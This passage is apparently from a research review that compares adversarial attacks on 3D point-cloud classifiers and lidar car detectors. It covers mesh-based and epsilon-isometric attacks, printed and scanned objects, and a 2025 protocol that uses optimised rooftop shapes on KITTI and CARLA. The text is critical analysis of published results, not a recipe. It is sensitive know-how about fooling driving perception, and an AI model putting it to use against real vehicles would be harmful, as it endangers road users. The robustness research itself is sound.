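| Mesh Attack, original paper | 90.2% | 98.0% | 59.4% |
| Mesh Attack, rerun in 2022 | 88.1% | 94.8% | 66.8% |
| Epsilon-isometric | 98.5% | 99.6% | 84.2% |
| Epsilon-isometric, tested under rotation, random rotations in the attack | 76.2% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
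| Epsilon-isometric, tested under rotation, worst rotations in the attack | 82.5% | 84.1% | 72.4% |

The two sets of Mesh Attack figures agree to within 8 percentage points, so the large advantage over attacks on points is probably real. Its exact size is uncertain because both mesh papers used closed meshes and compared their results with figures measured under other conditions.

Making the epsilon-isometric attack work under rotation lowered its success rate on PointNet from 98.5% to 82.5% and raised its Chamfer distance from 0.0031 to 0.0074. Without rotations, it had a smaller Chamfer distance on PointNet than Mesh Attack (0.0031 against 0.0054). This smaller distance is better evidence of subtlety than the attack's curvature score, because the attack's loss includes curvature but not Chamfer distance.

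### Printed and scanned objects

The published results from printed objects are few, and the studies chose the objects differently.

| Attack | Network | Objects printed | How the objects were chosen | Success after scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-distance attack | PointNet++ | 10 | not stated | 7 of 10 |
| GeoA³, version that deforms the surface | PointNet | 15 | successes in the resampling test | 11 of 15 |
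| Mesh Attack | PointNet | 15 | successes in the resampling test | 12 of 15 |
| Epsilon-isometric, random rotations | PointNet | 50 | random draw | 72.4% |
| Epsilon-isometric, worst rotations | PointNet | 50 | random draw | 80.1% |

Mesh Attack's 12 of 15 covers only objects that had already fooled the classifier digitally. If the same share of all its digital successes survived printing and scanning, its overall success rate on PointNet would be about 72%, against the 14% estimated earlier for GeoA³. The two mesh-based attacks therefore perform similarly after printing, while the attacks that start from points lose most of their effect before printing.

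Miao and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, since they printed 50 objects for each version and matched the objects between versions. With the worst rotations, the attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on the computer and 80.1% after scanning. With random rotations, the rates were 76.2% and 72.4%. With only 50 objects, the uncertainty is about 11 points either way, so the true loss from printing could be zero or more than 10 points. Simple counts of 50 objects would give multiples of 2%, so the researchers must have averaged several samples or poses for each scan, but the paper does not describe how.

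They also claim that no earlier algorithm kept its effect well after printing, because rough or self-crossing surfaces disturb the scanner. Their experiment doesn't test this claim because they printed only their own objects. Of the 15 Mesh Attack prints, 12 worked. Rough surfaces may well cause scanning errors, but a fair comparison would require printing objects from all the attacks and scanning them under the same conditions.

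None of these results comes with a control set of unaltered objects printed and scanned in the same way. This matters less for attacks with a random target, because accidental damage seldom produces one particular label out of 39, than for attacks where any wrong label counts. The attacked networks also all date from 2019 or earlier.

The scanners in these experiments captured whole objects. Tsai and colleagues, for example, obtained a mesh from the scan and sampled 50,000 random points from it before classification. A printed chair that fools PointNet after such a scan is evidence that its shape is adversarial, but it does not show whether the attack would work against a lidar, which captures only the side facing it and samples that side along fixed rays.

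### The 2025 protocol for detectors

In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Luo Cheng and colleagues argue that earlier claims about physical attacks are hard to reproduce because few researchers share their code or setups, and because differences in hardware prevent fair comparison. They themselves had to train a substitute for a published car-reconstruction method because its code was unavailable.

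The researchers optimised a mesh on KITTI training scenes, using ray tracing to calculate which lidar rays hit it. They then measured the drop in average precision on other KITTI scenes and in the driving simulator CARLA. Finally, they printed one object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real lidar.

The last level is the weakest. Cheng and colleagues present the printed object as evidence that the simulation closely matches reality, but they show only one scene and give no success rate over repeated scans. They also leave real tests out of the formal protocol because these are costly, complex and lack standard setups. Others can therefore use the protocol to reproduce the simulated results, but the gap between simulation and a real scan remains unmeasured.

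Their control, a plain sphere on the car's roof, is more informative. They compared it with shapes optimised from the same sphere. The table gives the relative drop in average precision for 3D boxes, using the better of the two optimised shapes for each detector.

| Detector | KITTI, plain sphere | KITTI, optimised shape | CARLA, plain sphere | CARLA, optimised shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 37.3% | 48.3% | 61.9% |
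| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

On KITTI the optimised shape always did more damage than the sphere, but in CARLA it did no better on three of the four detectors. A large object on a roof changes the car's outline whether or not the object's shape is optimised. The rerun of Tu and colleagues' rooftop attack did less damage to PV-RCNN on KITTI than the sphere did (7.0% against 21.5%), though a faithful copy of the original attack might have done better.

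In simulated traffic, the optimised shapes still lowered PointPillars' average precision more than the sphere did. Over four driving scenarios, average precision was 0.59 without an object, 0.51 with the sphere and 0.34 with either optimised shape. After the researchers added random noise to the scans, it was 0.66 without an object, 0.36 with the sphere and about 0.22 with either optimised shape. With noise, the sphere caused about two-thirds of the drop that the optimised shapes caused, compared with a third without noise. Noise also raised the detector's score on unaltered cars, which is hard to explain and makes the noisy results less reliable.

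Cheng and colleagues set the intensity of every point to zero to isolate the effect of shape, so their simulated results leave out any effect of the printed material's intensity. They also concede that size limits and smoothness penalties, which the mesh attacks on classifiers use too, do not adequately capture whether an object is physically feasible.
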